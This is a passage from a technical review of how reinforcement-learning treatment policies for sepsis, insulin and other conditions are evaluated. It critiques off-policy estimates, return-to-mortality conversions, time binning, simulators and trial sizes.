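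A policy also needs enough information to act. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) examined the AI Clinician with data from the emergency department, where doctors make many of the important early decisions, and asked whether those data are adequate for such models. The AI Clinician was built on 48 variables, including laboratory results that may not exist yet for a patient who has just arrived. A policy that ranks well in intensive care may therefore not rank well in the emergency department.

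### Random doses against trained policies

*Position*, the 2024 reassessment, is the broadest test of whether policies keep their ranking. It compared ten policies on nine measures, in 13 patient groups and under three rewards, using sepsis records from MIMIC-III. That makes 3,510 combinations. The study ran 17,550 evaluations, five times that number, which matches the five random seeds used in the experiments.

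Four of the ten policies came from reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, CQL, IQL and BCQ) and one from a model trained to imitate doctors. The other five were naive rules: random doses, no treatment, maximum doses, an alternating rule and a rule called "weight". The first of the three rewards was +100 for survival and −100 for death in hospital, and the second was the SOFA–lactate reward of Raghu and colleagues. The third used the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which hospitals use to spot patients who are deteriorating. It subtracted the patient's score, scaled to between 0 and 1, at each step and a further 1 for a death.

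These are the results for the whole test set under the NEWS2 reward. F1 measures agreement with the doctors' doses, and 1 is perfect:

| Policy | WIS | Doubly robust estimate | Agreement (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weight" rule | −3.78 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| DQN | −3.79 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 | 0.20 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 | 0.33 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 | 0.31 |
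| No treatment | −4.58 | −1.55 | 0.20 |
| Alternating rule | −4.58 | −0.54 | 0.20 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | −1.54 | 0.23 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| IQL | −5.83 | −0.51 | 0.34 |

The doctors' actual return was −4.39. Random dosing scores higher under WIS than the doctors and three of the four trained policies. The doubly robust estimates are even less believable. Under them, giving everyone the maximum dose of both drugs ranks second, and all ten policies, including no treatment, score far above the doctors.

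Three different policies have the same WIS score of −4.58. This could happen if a single patient carried nearly all the weight in each estimate. *Position* traces part of the instability to the estimated probabilities of the doctors' choices. These estimates were least accurate for rare doses, which receive the largest weights. A standard correction to the probabilities made the largest weights even larger, and some naive rules still beat the doctors under every reward.

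The NEWS2 reward would be a poor guide to mortality even if the estimates were exact. It subtracts the patient's scaled score at every step, and the penalty for death is only 1, the same as for one step at the maximum score. A patient who survives 14 steps with a scaled score of 0.3 therefore has an undiscounted return of −4.2, while one who dies after 3 steps with a score of 0.6 has a higher return of −1.8 − 1 = −2.8.

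Changing the reward changed which algorithm did best. *Position* counted how often each policy came first on a measure. DQN won most often under the NEWS2 reward and CQL under the survival reward. Under the SOFA–lactate reward, every trained algorithm won less often than the imitation model. The trained policies generally beat the naive rules under the survival reward, the closest of the three to a mortality measure. This order is more plausible, but the count of wins is hard to interpret because four of the nine measures favor policies that agree with doctors.

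*Position* also found groups in which reinforcement learning looked better. Among patients whose NEWS2 score fell quickly but fluctuated, CQL had a WIS score of −1.90, compared with −3.01 for the imitation model and −3.41 for the doctors. Random doses also scored higher than the doctors, at −3.14. The researchers formed the groups from how NEWS2 scores changed during treatment, so nobody could have identified these patients on arrival.

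### Seven rewards and one curve

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, compare policies trained on different rewards and report a death rate for each, using data from 14,012 patients in MIMIC-III. The rewards combine three pairs of measurements: SOFA and its shorter version, quick SOFA; blood pressure and lactate; and blood oxygen and clotting time. An algorithm learned the weight of each measurement from the doctors' decisions. None of the seven rewards includes a term for death.

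| Measurements in the reward | Estimated return | Reported mortality | 14.4 − 14 × return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA, quick SOFA | −0.0284 | 14.5% | 14.8% |
| Pressure, lactate | −0.1800 | 17.2% | 16.9% |
| Oxygen, clotting | −0.0253 | 14.7% | 14.8% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, pressure, lactate | 0.0291 | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, oxygen, clotting | 0.0365 | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Pressure, lactate, oxygen, clotting | 0.2307 | 11.3% | 11.2% |
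| All six | 0.1546 | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| *Doctors* | −0.0294 | 14.5% | 14.8% |

The last column gives death rates from a straight line fitted to Yu and Huang's figures. The line matches every reported death rate to within about 0.3 percentage points because Yu and Huang derived the death rates from the returns. They estimated each policy's return with a doubly robust method, then read its mortality off a return–mortality curve like the one Raghu and colleagues used. Ranking by return and ranking by mortality give different orders only where the returns are almost equal (14.7% at −0.0253 and 14.5% at −0.0284), and that difference is well within the stated margins of error.

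The mortality column therefore can't be used to test whether a higher return means fewer deaths, because its figures already rely on that assumption. Yu and Huang nevertheless report that leaving oxygen and clotting out of the reward raises mortality by 1.9 to 5.9 percentage points, and infer that these measurements can play an important role in treating sepsis. The evidence shows only that including these measurements in the reward raised the estimated return.

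The margins of error are also too narrow. Yu and Huang give ±0.4 to ±0.6 percentage points, but they built the curve from a fifth of the data, or about 2,800 patients. At a death rate of 14.5%, even a direct count of deaths in a group that size has a 95% margin of about ±1.3 points. Their margins are probably too narrow because the calculation treats each patient's many hourly steps as separate pieces of evidence.

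Confounding by indication may also have influenced the estimates, because the learned policies gave about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than doctors.

### When return and mortality disagree

The results in *medDreamer* (2025) look more informative at first, because ranking the policies by mortality gives a very different order from ranking them by WIS. The medDreamer system learns a simulator of patients from irregular records and trains its policy partly on simulated treatment. The paper compares it with six other trained policies on 21,233 patients with sepsis and 21,595 on ventilators:

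| Policy | Sepsis: WIS | Sepsis: estimated mortality | Ventilation: WIS | Ventilation: estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medDreamer | 9.25 | 14.25% | 24.06 | 12.44% |
| Dreamer | 6.85 | 15.37% | 12.95 | 13.96% |
| MBRL-BNN | 4.90 | 16.87% | 6.34 | 16.70% |
| MBRL-GMM | −0.74 | 17.53% | 4.09 | 16.80% |
| DDQN | 10.10 | 17.77% | 7.85 | 21.50% |
| EZ-Vent | 10.13 | 18.47% | 7.09 | 13.78% |
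| DeepVent | 10.42 | 19.39% | 7.71 | 13.80% |
| *Doctors* | 4.87 | 23.44% | 13.31 | 18.27% |
| *Random doses* | 2.17 | not given | 9.93 | not given |

For sepsis, DeepVent has the best WIS score of the seven trained policies but the highest estimated mortality. The rank correlation between the two measures is −0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For ventilation, four policies have worse WIS scores than random doses but lower estimated mortality than the doctors.

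The mortality figures also come from return–mortality curves, not from counting deaths under the policies. A learned model predicts the average return for the recommended doses, and the curves convert that return into a mortality percentage. The disagreement in the table is therefore between two estimates of return, one from WIS and one from the learned model.

The mortality percentages can mean little, as MBRL-GMM's results show. The method scored below random doses on sepsis, and *medDreamer* concludes that it had not learned a meaningful model of patients. Yet the mortality column lists almost 6 fewer deaths per 100 patients for MBRL-GMM than for the doctors.

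The curves are informative because their vertical axis shows deaths that occurred. For medDreamer, patients with higher predicted returns died less often. For DeepVent, EZ-Vent and DDQN, the curves were flat or noisy. For Dreamer on sepsis, mortality rose with predicted return, which *medDreamer* attributes to a mismatch between the learned reward and patient outcomes.

That interpretation is probably right. The deaths happened under the doctors' treatment, while the returns were predictions for Dreamer's, so the two could in principle diverge. But Dreamer would then have to produce better outcomes for the patients who were most likely to die than for those who were least likely to, and wrong predictions are a simpler explanation.

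A rising curve also makes the conversion meaningless, since a better return would correspond to more deaths. Dreamer still has the second-lowest estimated mortality for sepsis. A flat curve gives almost the same death rate for any return, which may explain why DeepVent's 95% interval runs only from 19.38% to 19.39%. Even a simple count of deaths among all 21,233 patients would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point either way.

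The headline figures for medDreamer also need correcting. Its estimated sepsis mortality of 14.25% is below the lower end of its printed interval, 14.6%. The paper reports a reduction of 11.19 percentage points compared with doctors, but the figures in its table differ by 9.19 points.

A falling curve is a useful check on how a model ranks patients, but it doesn't test how the model ranks policies, because a model that ignored treatment and predicted returns only from severity on arrival would also produce a falling curve.

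### Survival among patients who matched

In *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records* (2024), Choi, Oh and colleagues averaged the survival of test patients whose doctors had given the dose the policy recommended, so they didn't need to convert returns. They trained 500 models on 16,744 admissions and tested them on another 4,183. Average survival among matching patients was 84.3%, compared with 76.45% for all patients in MIMIC-III, and the matching patients' survival was above that overall rate for every model.

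Choi and colleagues take the consistency of this result as a sign of safety, but it could equally mean that all 500 models share the same bias. The method compares patients who received different treatments without adjusting for how ill they were. In the earlier example of 200 patients, it would estimate 73% survival under a policy of never giving the drug, when the true rate is 55%.

The doses in the study suggest that this matters. Doctors gave no vasopressor in 84% of decisions, and the policy matched 67% of those. When doctors did give one, the policy matched the dose level only about 20% of the time. Roughly 95% of the matching vasopressor decisions were therefore decisions to give none, and patients who need no vasopressor tend to be less ill.

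Choi and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, which they obtained by comparing the 500 models' results with the overall survival rate. The test shows that repeated training produces similar results on the same patients, but not how much the results would vary with different patients or whether the policy caused the difference.

They then picked the model with the highest survival among matching patients and tested it on 14,875 patients in another database, eICU. Survival was 87.2% among matching patients and 80.2% overall. Because these patients were not used to pick the best of the 500 models, luck in the first test set can't fully explain the result. But if doctors in the eICU hospitals also give vasopressors mainly to sicker patients, the same bias will appear there.

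### When a death rate adds information

If survival is the only reward and there is no discounting, the death rate is just the return in different units. Reporting both is harmless but adds no evidence.

Converting returns to death rates is misleading when the reward includes anything besides survival. In the earlier example of policies A and B, the bonus for steady blood pressure raises B's return to 9.05, just above A's 9.0. These returns convert to death rates of 19.8% for B and 20% for A. A table would therefore show B with the higher return and the lower mortality, although 22% of its patients actually die.

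Researchers can avoid this by estimating deaths directly as well as the return, using importance sampling or fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) as described earlier. The ranking by deaths can then differ from the ranking by return. If the rankings differ for the same policies, patients and method, the reward is the likely cause, provided that the weight is spread across enough patients.

*Position* comes closest to this design, because its five naive rules stay the same under all three rewards. The trained policies change with the reward, so a change in their ranking mixes the effects of retraining and the new measure.

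Estimating deaths directly doesn't solve the problems of evaluation itself. The 2026 sepsis study by Pei and colleagues rewarded only survival, so no other terms could distort the return. Without discounting, the values reported earlier for its three policies guided by a value model convert to these death rates:

| Policy | Death rate from doubly robust estimate | Death rate from FQE |
|---|---|---|
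| Picks the best-rated of eight imitated doses | 6.0% | 14.5% |
| Picks the best-rated of all 25 doses | 3.5% | 15.8% |
| Favours better-rated doses at random | −6.8% | 19.2% |

The impossible negative rate comes from the value above 1 noted earlier. Both methods estimate the same outcome, so the reward can't be why they rank the policies in opposite orders. The policies are hard to rank here because few patients received treatment that matched them.

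## What happens when learned policies treat simulated patients?

In a simulator, the learned policy chooses every dose for every patient, so researchers can count outcomes directly instead of searching for the few patients whose doctors happened to agree with it. If 20% of 10,000 simulated patients die, the 95% margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 16 points for 25 matching patients in hospital records. Researchers can also have the simulator produce a set of records, run a retrospective evaluation on them and compare its prediction with the counted outcomes, which would take a clinical trial with real patients.

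Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 45 relied on retrospective evaluation alone. Two used a simulator and three tested their policies on people. In 43 of the 50, the researchers first binned the records, which means sorting them into fixed time intervals, such as the four-hour blocks of the standard sepsis set-up. Frost and colleagues ran a simulated trial to find out how binning affects the policies.

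### A simulated trial of insulin dosing

The trial used the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies for automatic insulin systems. The trial kept the reward fixed and changed the records, whereas the earlier insulin experiments changed the reward.

The 30 virtual patients were ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. Eighteen were used for training, six for validation and six for the final test. Each course of treatment lasts up to 48 hours. At each decision, the policy receives the patient's glucose, insulin rate, recent carbohydrate intake and the time of day, and sets a new insulin rate. The next decision comes after a random wait of ten minutes to two hours, because hospital staff do not adjust doses on a fixed schedule.

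The simulated clinician was a learned policy that Frost and colleagues saved partway through training, at 70–80% of its best performance, so that it was competent but left room for improvement. It produced 10 million ten-minute steps of treatment, which the researchers prepared in four ways. One version kept the real decision times. Another treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, so that an insulin rate held for an hour became six separate choices. The last two averaged the records into two-hour and four-hour bins.

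They then trained three algorithms on each version, 50 times each. Behavioural cloning imitates the clinician. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) and conservative Q-learning (CQL) search for better doses while staying close to the recorded ones. Each trained policy treated the six test patients 30 times.

| Training records | Return when the policies treated patients | Return that fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) predicted |
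|---|---|---|
| Real decision times | Well above the clinician for IQL and CQL | Close to the return achieved |
| Ten-minute decisions | No better than the clinician, except for a modest gain with IQL | Close to the return achieved |
| Two-hour bins | No better than the clinician | Far too high |
| Four-hour bins | Worse than the clinician for all three algorithms | Far too high |

The policies trained on four-hour bins scored up to 60% lower than those trained on real decision times. FQE predicted returns for the binned records that were 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. A researcher with only the records would have concluded that these policies beat the clinician, but they matched the clinician at best. The ratios come from a scale on which random dosing scores 0 and the clinician scores 1, so they cannot be converted into a number of patients helped.

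FQE went wrong because it learned from the same binned records as the policies. If binning made a harmful dose look good, the algorithm chose that dose and FQE then scored it highly.

### Time in range and early termination

Frost and colleagues also reported two clinical endpoints: the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and the share of courses that end early because glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600 mg/dL. Ending early is the closest equivalent to death in this simulator.

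With IQL and CQL, policies trained on real decision times had the highest time in range, matching or exceeding the clinician's. Every kind of resampling lowered it. The order was slightly different for early termination, where rates tended to be lowest with the ten-minute records and highest with the binned ones. Only the policies trained on real decision times improved consistently on both endpoints.

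Imitation did worst. When behavioural cloning learned from binned records, the share of courses that ended early approached 100%. Behavioural cloning doesn't use the reward, so a faulty reward can't explain this failure.

The endpoints are worth having because the return can move against them. Frost and colleagues write that a better score means more time in range, fewer early terminations or both, but their formula allows exceptions. Each ten-minute step earns about 51 points at a glucose of 112 mg/dL and 11.5 points at 170, and loses about 10 points at 250. Compare two patients who each complete the 48 hours:

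| Glucose over 48 hours | Time in range | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 170 mg/dL throughout | 100% | about 3,300 |
| 112 mg/dL for half the time, 250 for the other half | 50% | about 5,900 |

The second patient earns almost 80% more reward with half the time in range. In the trial itself, return and time in range mostly rose and fell together, so this flaw probably did not affect the main comparison.

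### How binning puts events in the wrong order

To see what binning does to a record, take a patient on an insulin infusion:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:00–12:00 | Glucose averages 120 mg/dL |
| 13:00 | Glucose reaches 250 |
| 13:14 | A nurse raises the insulin rate |
| 15:00 | Glucose is down to 160 |

The nurse's decision belongs to the 12:00–16:00 bin. The researcher has to decide which glucose readings to pair with it as the patient's state, and both of the obvious choices distort the record:

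| Readings used as the state | State | Action | What the algorithm learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bin (12:00–16:00) | 205 | Insulin raised | A state that already includes the effect of the insulin |
| Bin before (08:00–12:00) | 120 | Insulin raised | A patient with normal glucose who got more insulin, after which her glucose rose to 205 |

The first choice is an indexing error, because the state should contain only what the nurse knew when she acted. Tang and colleagues examine this error in *Off by a Beat* (2026). A made-up sepsis example shows that the error can cause deaths even when the reward is survival.

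Suppose 200 patients all start a four-hour bin with low blood pressure, and doctors give a vasopressor to half of them at random. The drug restores pressure in 70 of the 100 treated patients. If the researcher uses the average pressure from the same bin as the state, the records look like this:

| Pressure in the record | Vasopressor | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | 70 | 14 (20%) |
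| Low | Yes | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Low | No | 100 | 45 (45%) |

The only treated patients with low pressure in the record are those in whom the drug failed, so an algorithm would learn to withhold the drug when pressure is low. A retrospective evaluation on the same records would apply the 45% death rate to all 130 patients with low pressure and the 20% rate to the other 70, for a total of about 73 deaths. The policy would look better than the doctors' care, under which 80 patients died.

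At the bedside, all 200 patients start with low pressure. The policy treats none of them, and 90 die. If the researcher had used the pressure from before each decision, the records would have shown a death rate of 35% with the drug and 45% without it. The algorithm would then have learned to treat everyone, and 70 patients would have died.

Researchers usually avoid this by taking the state from the previous bin, as Frost and colleagues did. This causes the second distortion, in which the event that prompted a decision appears to result from it. The team measured how often this happens in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They looked at cases where staff raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading, or reduced or stopped it after a low one. In more than 70% of these cases, the reading and the response fell in the same bin, so binning reversed their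 order. Wider bins reversed the order in more cases.

The reason is that staff respond quickly. The median delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. If a high reading is equally likely at any moment in a bin of W minutes, the chance that a response 14 minutes later falls in the same bin is

1 − 14/W

which is 77% for one-hour bins and 94% for four-hour bins.

Averaging also hides emergencies. A glucose of 50 followed by one of 190 averages 120, so a dangerous low and a high reading become one normal value. Averaging similarly turns several dose changes within one bin into a single dose that nobody chose.

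### Shorter steps or real decision times?

The simplest remedy to try is a shorter time step. Sun and Tang compared sepsis policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours. When they used a fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour, steps of one and two hours gave the best and most stable results overall. This agrees with the insulin trial, but it rests on retrospective evaluation, which gave misleading results on binned records in that trial. Even one-hour bins would reverse most of the insulin decisions above.

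The ten-minute records had no averaging and no reversed events, and FQE predicted the returns of policies trained on them fairly accurately. Yet these policies were worse than those trained on real decision times. Frost and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on ten-minute records learns to choose doses that it can correct ten minutes later. If the next decision comes after two hours, a high insulin rate meant for ten minutes runs twelve times as long.

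These policies still did worse than expected when they could adjust the dose every ten minutes. A two-hour infusion then takes twelve decisions instead of one, so there are more chances for a small error to put the patient in a condition that the records don't cover.

Their preferred remedy is to keep the real decision times and include the waiting time in the learning rule. If the clinician held a dose for Δt steps, the estimate moves towards

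r + γ^Δt × V(s′)

where r is the discounted sum of the rewards during the wait and V(s′) is the value of the patient's state at the next decision. With γ = 0.99, the value after a ten-minute wait counts for 99% and the value after a two-hour wait for 89%. The algorithm therefore learns what a dose does over the time it will actually run.

The size of these effects may not carry over to sepsis. The waits in the simulator were random, whereas real staff return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. The simulated patients had only a few measurements each, so averaging may have destroyed more of the useful information than it would in a full hospital record. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) explain in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the study, that they tested only FQE because importance sampling works poorly when doses can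 take any value. Most sepsis studies use 25 fixed dose combinations, and many use importance sampling. The trial had only six test patients, too few to show much about how the harm varies from person to person.

### A heavier penalty with a worse result

Simulators also let researchers change one weight in a reward and see how patient outcomes change. *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward* (Liu, 2026) applies this method to a problem in which treating one patient affects the others. Antibiotics cure infections but also favor resistant bacteria, which can then spread through the ward.

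The simulated ward has room for 200 patients and runs for 30 days. The policy chooses among antibiotics that differ in strength, cost and remaining effect on resistant bacteria. Its reward combines treatment success, resistance, cost and side effects. Over 50 runs, Liu compared the trained policy with random prescribing:

| | Trained policy | Random prescribing |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant share of bacteria at the end | 48.2% | 62.6% |
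| Infected patients cured | 48.2% | 32.9% |

Random prescribing is a weak baseline because no hospital chooses antibiotics that way. Among the policies trained with different penalties for resistance, the one with the highest penalty ended with the most resistance and cured the fewest patients.

An ideal algorithm could not produce this result if the reward charged for the same resistance that Liu counted at the end. Let X be the amount of resistance under a policy and E everything else in its reward. Policy A is the best one for a low penalty λ₁, and policy B is the best one for a higher penalty λ₂. Then

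E(A) − λ₁X(A) ≥ E(B) − λ₁X(B)

E(B) − λ₂X(B) ≥ E(A) − λ₂X(A)

Adding the two lines and cancelling E leaves

(λ₂ − λ₁) × (X(A) − X(B)) ≥ 0

so B can't have more resistance than A. Either training failed to find the best policy for the high penalty, or the reward charged for something other than resistance at the end of the month. For example, a penalty that discouraged strong antibiotics could leave infections uncured for longer and give resistant bacteria more time to spread. In both cases, the designer would have learned of the problem only by counting resistant bacteria and cures, since a larger penalty looks like a stronger commitment to reducing resistance.

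A penalty can also work as intended and still involve a hard choice. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) simulates the first trials of a new drug in people, which look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. The policy assigns doses to the participants, and its reward includes a penalty for dose-limiting toxicity, meaning side effects too severe to allow a higher dose. The study trained policies with and without that penalty:

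| Result per simulated trial | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the right dose | 56.1% | 59.5–60.5% |
| Average number of severe toxic reactions | 6.5 | 9.1–9.8 |
| Share of patients treated unsafely | 17.7% | 32–36% |
| Chance of stopping the trial by mistake | 3.5% | 0.4–0.8% |

Without the penalty, about four more trials in every 100 would find the right dose, but those 100 trials would also cause roughly 260 to 330 additional severe reactions. Trial participants would suffer these reactions, while the benefit of finding the right dose would go to later patients. An ethics committee could judge that tradeoff if the two counts were reported separately, whereas a single score would hide it.

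### Deaths in a simulated immune system

A simulator can also test treatments that no doctor has given, which patient records can't. Petersen, Yang and colleagues (2018) used one in *Precision medicine as a control problem* to test a new kind of sepsis treatment. Their policy adjusts several cytokines rather than fluids and vasopressors. Cytokines are small proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other. Earlier trials of drugs aimed at single cytokines had enrolled more than 30,000 patients without producing a successful treatment. Petersen and colleagues thought a treatment might need to change several cytokines together and keep adapting to the patient.

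The simulator is an agent-based model, in which many simulated cells follow simple rules and the course of the disease emerges from their interactions. It represents the lining of the blood vessels as a grid of 101 by 101 points, each with levels of infection, tissue damage and 12 cytokines. Five settings define a patient, including the size of the initial injury, how invasive the microbes are and how resilient the patient is.

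| Simulated patients | Deaths without the policy | Deaths with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The one used for training | not given here | 0% |
| 500 others chosen at random | 49% on average, from 1% to 99% | 0.8% |

These are counted deaths rather than converted returns, and the policy had not trained on the 500 other patients. The 0.8% figure is therefore strong evidence that the policy controls the simulated disease, but much weaker evidence that it would control real sepsis. Simulated patients can only heal, die of infection or die of a disordered immune response, so the model excludes deaths from heart failure or from side effects it omits. The model correctly reproduced the failure of earlier single-cytokine treatments, which is reassuring. But this doesn't show that it can correctly predict the success of a more complex treatment, and there were no successful trials to check it against.

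Choudhary and colleagues built the ICU-Sepsis simulator from hospital records. It is closer to ordinary care because its policies choose among the usual fluids and vasopressors. A policy's average return is the share of simulated patients who survive under it.

Failures are easier to diagnose in the simulator than in hospital records. The simulator has few enough states that researchers can calculate the best possible survival rate, which is 88%. If an algorithm's policy reaches only 79%, the algorithm is responsible for the 9 fewer survivors per 100 patients, because the reward is the outcome and the simulator's rules are the same for both policies. In a study on hospital records, the same shortfall could come from the reward, the algorithm, confounding or the evaluation. However, researchers can't use the simulator to learn how a policy trained on SOFA or lactate would fare unless they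 train on that reward and then count survivors separately.

### How far to trust a simulated death rate

These counts are exact for the simulator, but it's uncertain whether they hold for patients. Training makes the problem worse, because the algorithm will find any treatment that looks effective only because the simulator is wrong. This probably happened when Choudhary and colleagues allowed rarer treatments in ICU-Sepsis. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of learned patient simulators, warns that an inaccurate simulator can amplify bias in the records it was learned from.

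Simulated measurements may also have less error than real ones. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) simulates prostate cancer, which doctors track with a blood marker called PSA. A simple rule pauses treatment when PSA has halved and restarts it when PSA returns to its starting level. With accurate readings, the rule kept the cancer from progressing for 29.6 months on average, compared with 15.8 months for continuous treatment. With random errors in the readings, the rule's average fell to 16.5 months, while continuous treatment, which doesn't depend on PSA, stayed at 15.8. A learned policy that reacts to every measurement could be just as sensitive to measurement error.

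Another assumption is that the policy can always carry out its choice. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) uses a simulation of chronic disease to compare a policy that accounts for how often treatment options will be available with one that relies on a fixed assumption about availability. The first lowered systolic blood pressure by 13.9 mmHg and the second by 11.3. The paper adds that only the first policy adapts when more options become available. Its diabetes results support this, but its blood pressure results don't, since the first policy improved by 0.4 mmHg and the second by 0.5.

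The easiest way to check a simulator against real patients is to test how well it matches what happened under their doctors' usual care. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) describes a simulator learned from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. Given one patient who died in hospital and one who survived, the simulator assigns the higher risk to the one who died 93.7% of the time. Its simulated stays in intensive care average 2.92 days, against 2.80 for real stays. Both results concern usual care, so they are weak evidence about what would happen at other doses, as is the similar check of the AI Clinician's model.

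Another of its checks is more relevant to treatment policies. It compared two groups of patients on support for a single organ. One group had needed no support before and was getting worse, while the other had needed support for two organs and was improving. In the records, the groups' chances of recovery over the next 24 hours differed by 6 to 7 percentage points, even after matching. The learned simulator reproduced this difference, but simpler models that describe a patient by a compact current state missed it. A policy trained in one of those simpler models would treat both groups alike, and its simulated death rate would not reveal the mistake.

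## Which outcomes should count, and what have tests on patients measured?

Most studies of sepsis and ventilator policies judge them by deaths, because nearly every patient wants to survive and hospitals seldom record a death wrongly. Checking whether a patient was alive on day 90 takes no judgment, whereas a SOFA score depends on which blood tests doctors ordered that day, and two assessors can disagree about a patient's disability. Counting deaths also guards against treatments that improve a measurement but harm the patient, as several did in the surrogate-endpoint trials.

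But a death count doesn't measure how survivors live. If the woman with pneumonia goes home on dialysis and can no longer live alone, she counts the same as if she had recovered fully. The count also leaves out what she wanted. If she had told her doctors that she would refuse months on a ventilator, and she dies after they respect that, her death still counts as a failure.

The number of deaths counted also depends on when counting stops, as in the earlier example of generous and restricted fluid. Over a short period, a policy can appear to save lives when it only delays deaths. If some patients die on day 30 instead of day 26, 28-day mortality falls even though none of them recovered.

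### Deaths after a decision to stop treatment

Some patients die after their doctors switch to comfort care only, which means stopping life support and treating pain and distress. Doctors do this because treatment has failed or the patient doesn't want it. In the records, the vasopressor dose drops to zero in a very sick patient, who then dies. An algorithm whose data don't include the decision may learn to lower the dose for other patients who look equally sick.

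A made-up example shows how this can happen. Doctors give higher vasopressor doses to patients with higher lactate, unless they have switched to comfort care:

| | Lactate of 3 mmol/L | Lactate of 10 mmol/L |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on comfort care, who get no vasopressor | 5 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Average dose for the others (µg per kg per minute) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Average dose for all 100 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

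A policy that imitates the average dose gives less vasopressor as lactate rises, even though doctors give more to every patient they are still trying to save.

Ren and Liao (2026) call this kind of copying "toxic mimicry" in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*. They audited two sepsis policies trained on MIMIC-III by changing a patient's measurements and checking whether the recommended dose moved in the direction that sepsis guidelines support. One policy, the Medical Decision Transformer, lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose. The other, which had extra safeguards including conservative Q-learning, adjusted its doses in line with the guidelines.

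The first policy behaves as it would if it had learned to copy treatment withdrawal, but changing the inputs shows only how a policy responds, not which records led to that response. The audit also measures agreement with guidelines, so a policy could pass it without saving any lives. However, the audit can expose a dangerous pattern before the policy is used to treat anyone.

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimates return rather than agreement with doctors, so Ren and Liao's claim that it can't detect toxic mimicry because it assesses only imitation is too strong. If the reward is survival, comfort care can even bias FQE against stopping treatment. Nearly all patients die after doctors withdraw life support, so stopping a vasopressor looks deadly even for a recovering patient who no longer needs it, unless the state includes enough information to distinguish that patient from a dying one.

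One might leave comfort-care deaths out of the count, but in a trial this can hide harm. Suppose a new policy makes patients sicker, and more families then choose comfort care:

| Per 100 patients | Usual care | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths after a switch to comfort care | 10 | 15 |
| Other deaths | 10 | 9 |
| All deaths | 20 | 24 |
| Death rate without the comfort-care patients | 10 of 90 (11.1%) | 9 of 85 (10.6%) |

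The new policy causes four more deaths, but it looks slightly better when patients who switched to comfort care are excluded. Researchers should therefore count every death and report the number of switches to comfort care separately.

### How many patients a trial needs

Deaths are also an expensive outcome to study. Let p₁ be the death rate under usual care and p₂ the rate under the new policy. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its power) and a two-sided 5% significance test, the number of patients in each arm is about

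n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 20% to 18%, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.148) / 0.0004 ≈ 6,000

or about 12,000 patients in total. The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving the benefit roughly quadruples the trial.

The same formula shows how large a trial would have to be if the retrospective estimates in earlier sections were right:

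| Claimed or assumed fall in the death rate | Patients per arm |
|---|---|
| 17% to 1.4% (AI Clinician, converted from its estimated value) | about 50 |
| 23.4% to 14.3% (*medDreamer*, sepsis) | about 280 |
| 13.9% to 11.2% (Raghu and colleagues) | about 2,400 |
| 20% to 18% | about 6,000 |
| 20% to 19% | about 25,000 |

If the AI Clinician's estimate were right, a trial of 100 patients would probably show it, so a researcher who thinks that trial would be too small to be worth running doesn't really believe the estimate.

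Effects that large would be extraordinary, because intensive-care trials rarely find any effect on deaths. Mac Sweeney's *Critical Care Trials Reporting a Mortality Effect* collects the adult trials that report a benefit or harm. It sorts them by whether the effect appeared in the main analysis, a secondary one or a subgroup, and by whether later trials replicated it.

Trial size is part of the reason. If a treatment lowers the death rate from 20% to 18%, a trial with 1,000 patients per arm has only a 21% chance of detecting the difference. Even the NICE-SUGAR trial of glucose control, with about 3,000 patients per arm, had only about a 63% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one it found.

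A positive result is also less trustworthy when it comes from a small trial. Suppose researchers run 100 trials with 1,000 patients per arm, and only 10 of the treatments work, each lowering deaths from 20% to 18%. About two of those 10 trials will show a significant benefit. About two of the 90 trials of useless treatments will also show one by chance, so roughly half of the positive results are false. The true positives overstate the benefit, because a trial of this size gives a significant result only if the measured difference is at least 3.4 points, and the true difference is 2.

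### Ventilator-free days and disability scales

Researchers often choose an outcome that can be tested with fewer patients. For ventilator policies, a common choice is ventilator-free days, usually the number of days out of the first 28 that a patient is alive and breathing without a ventilator. A patient who dies within the 28 days scores zero, as does one who survives but spends all 28 days on the ventilator.

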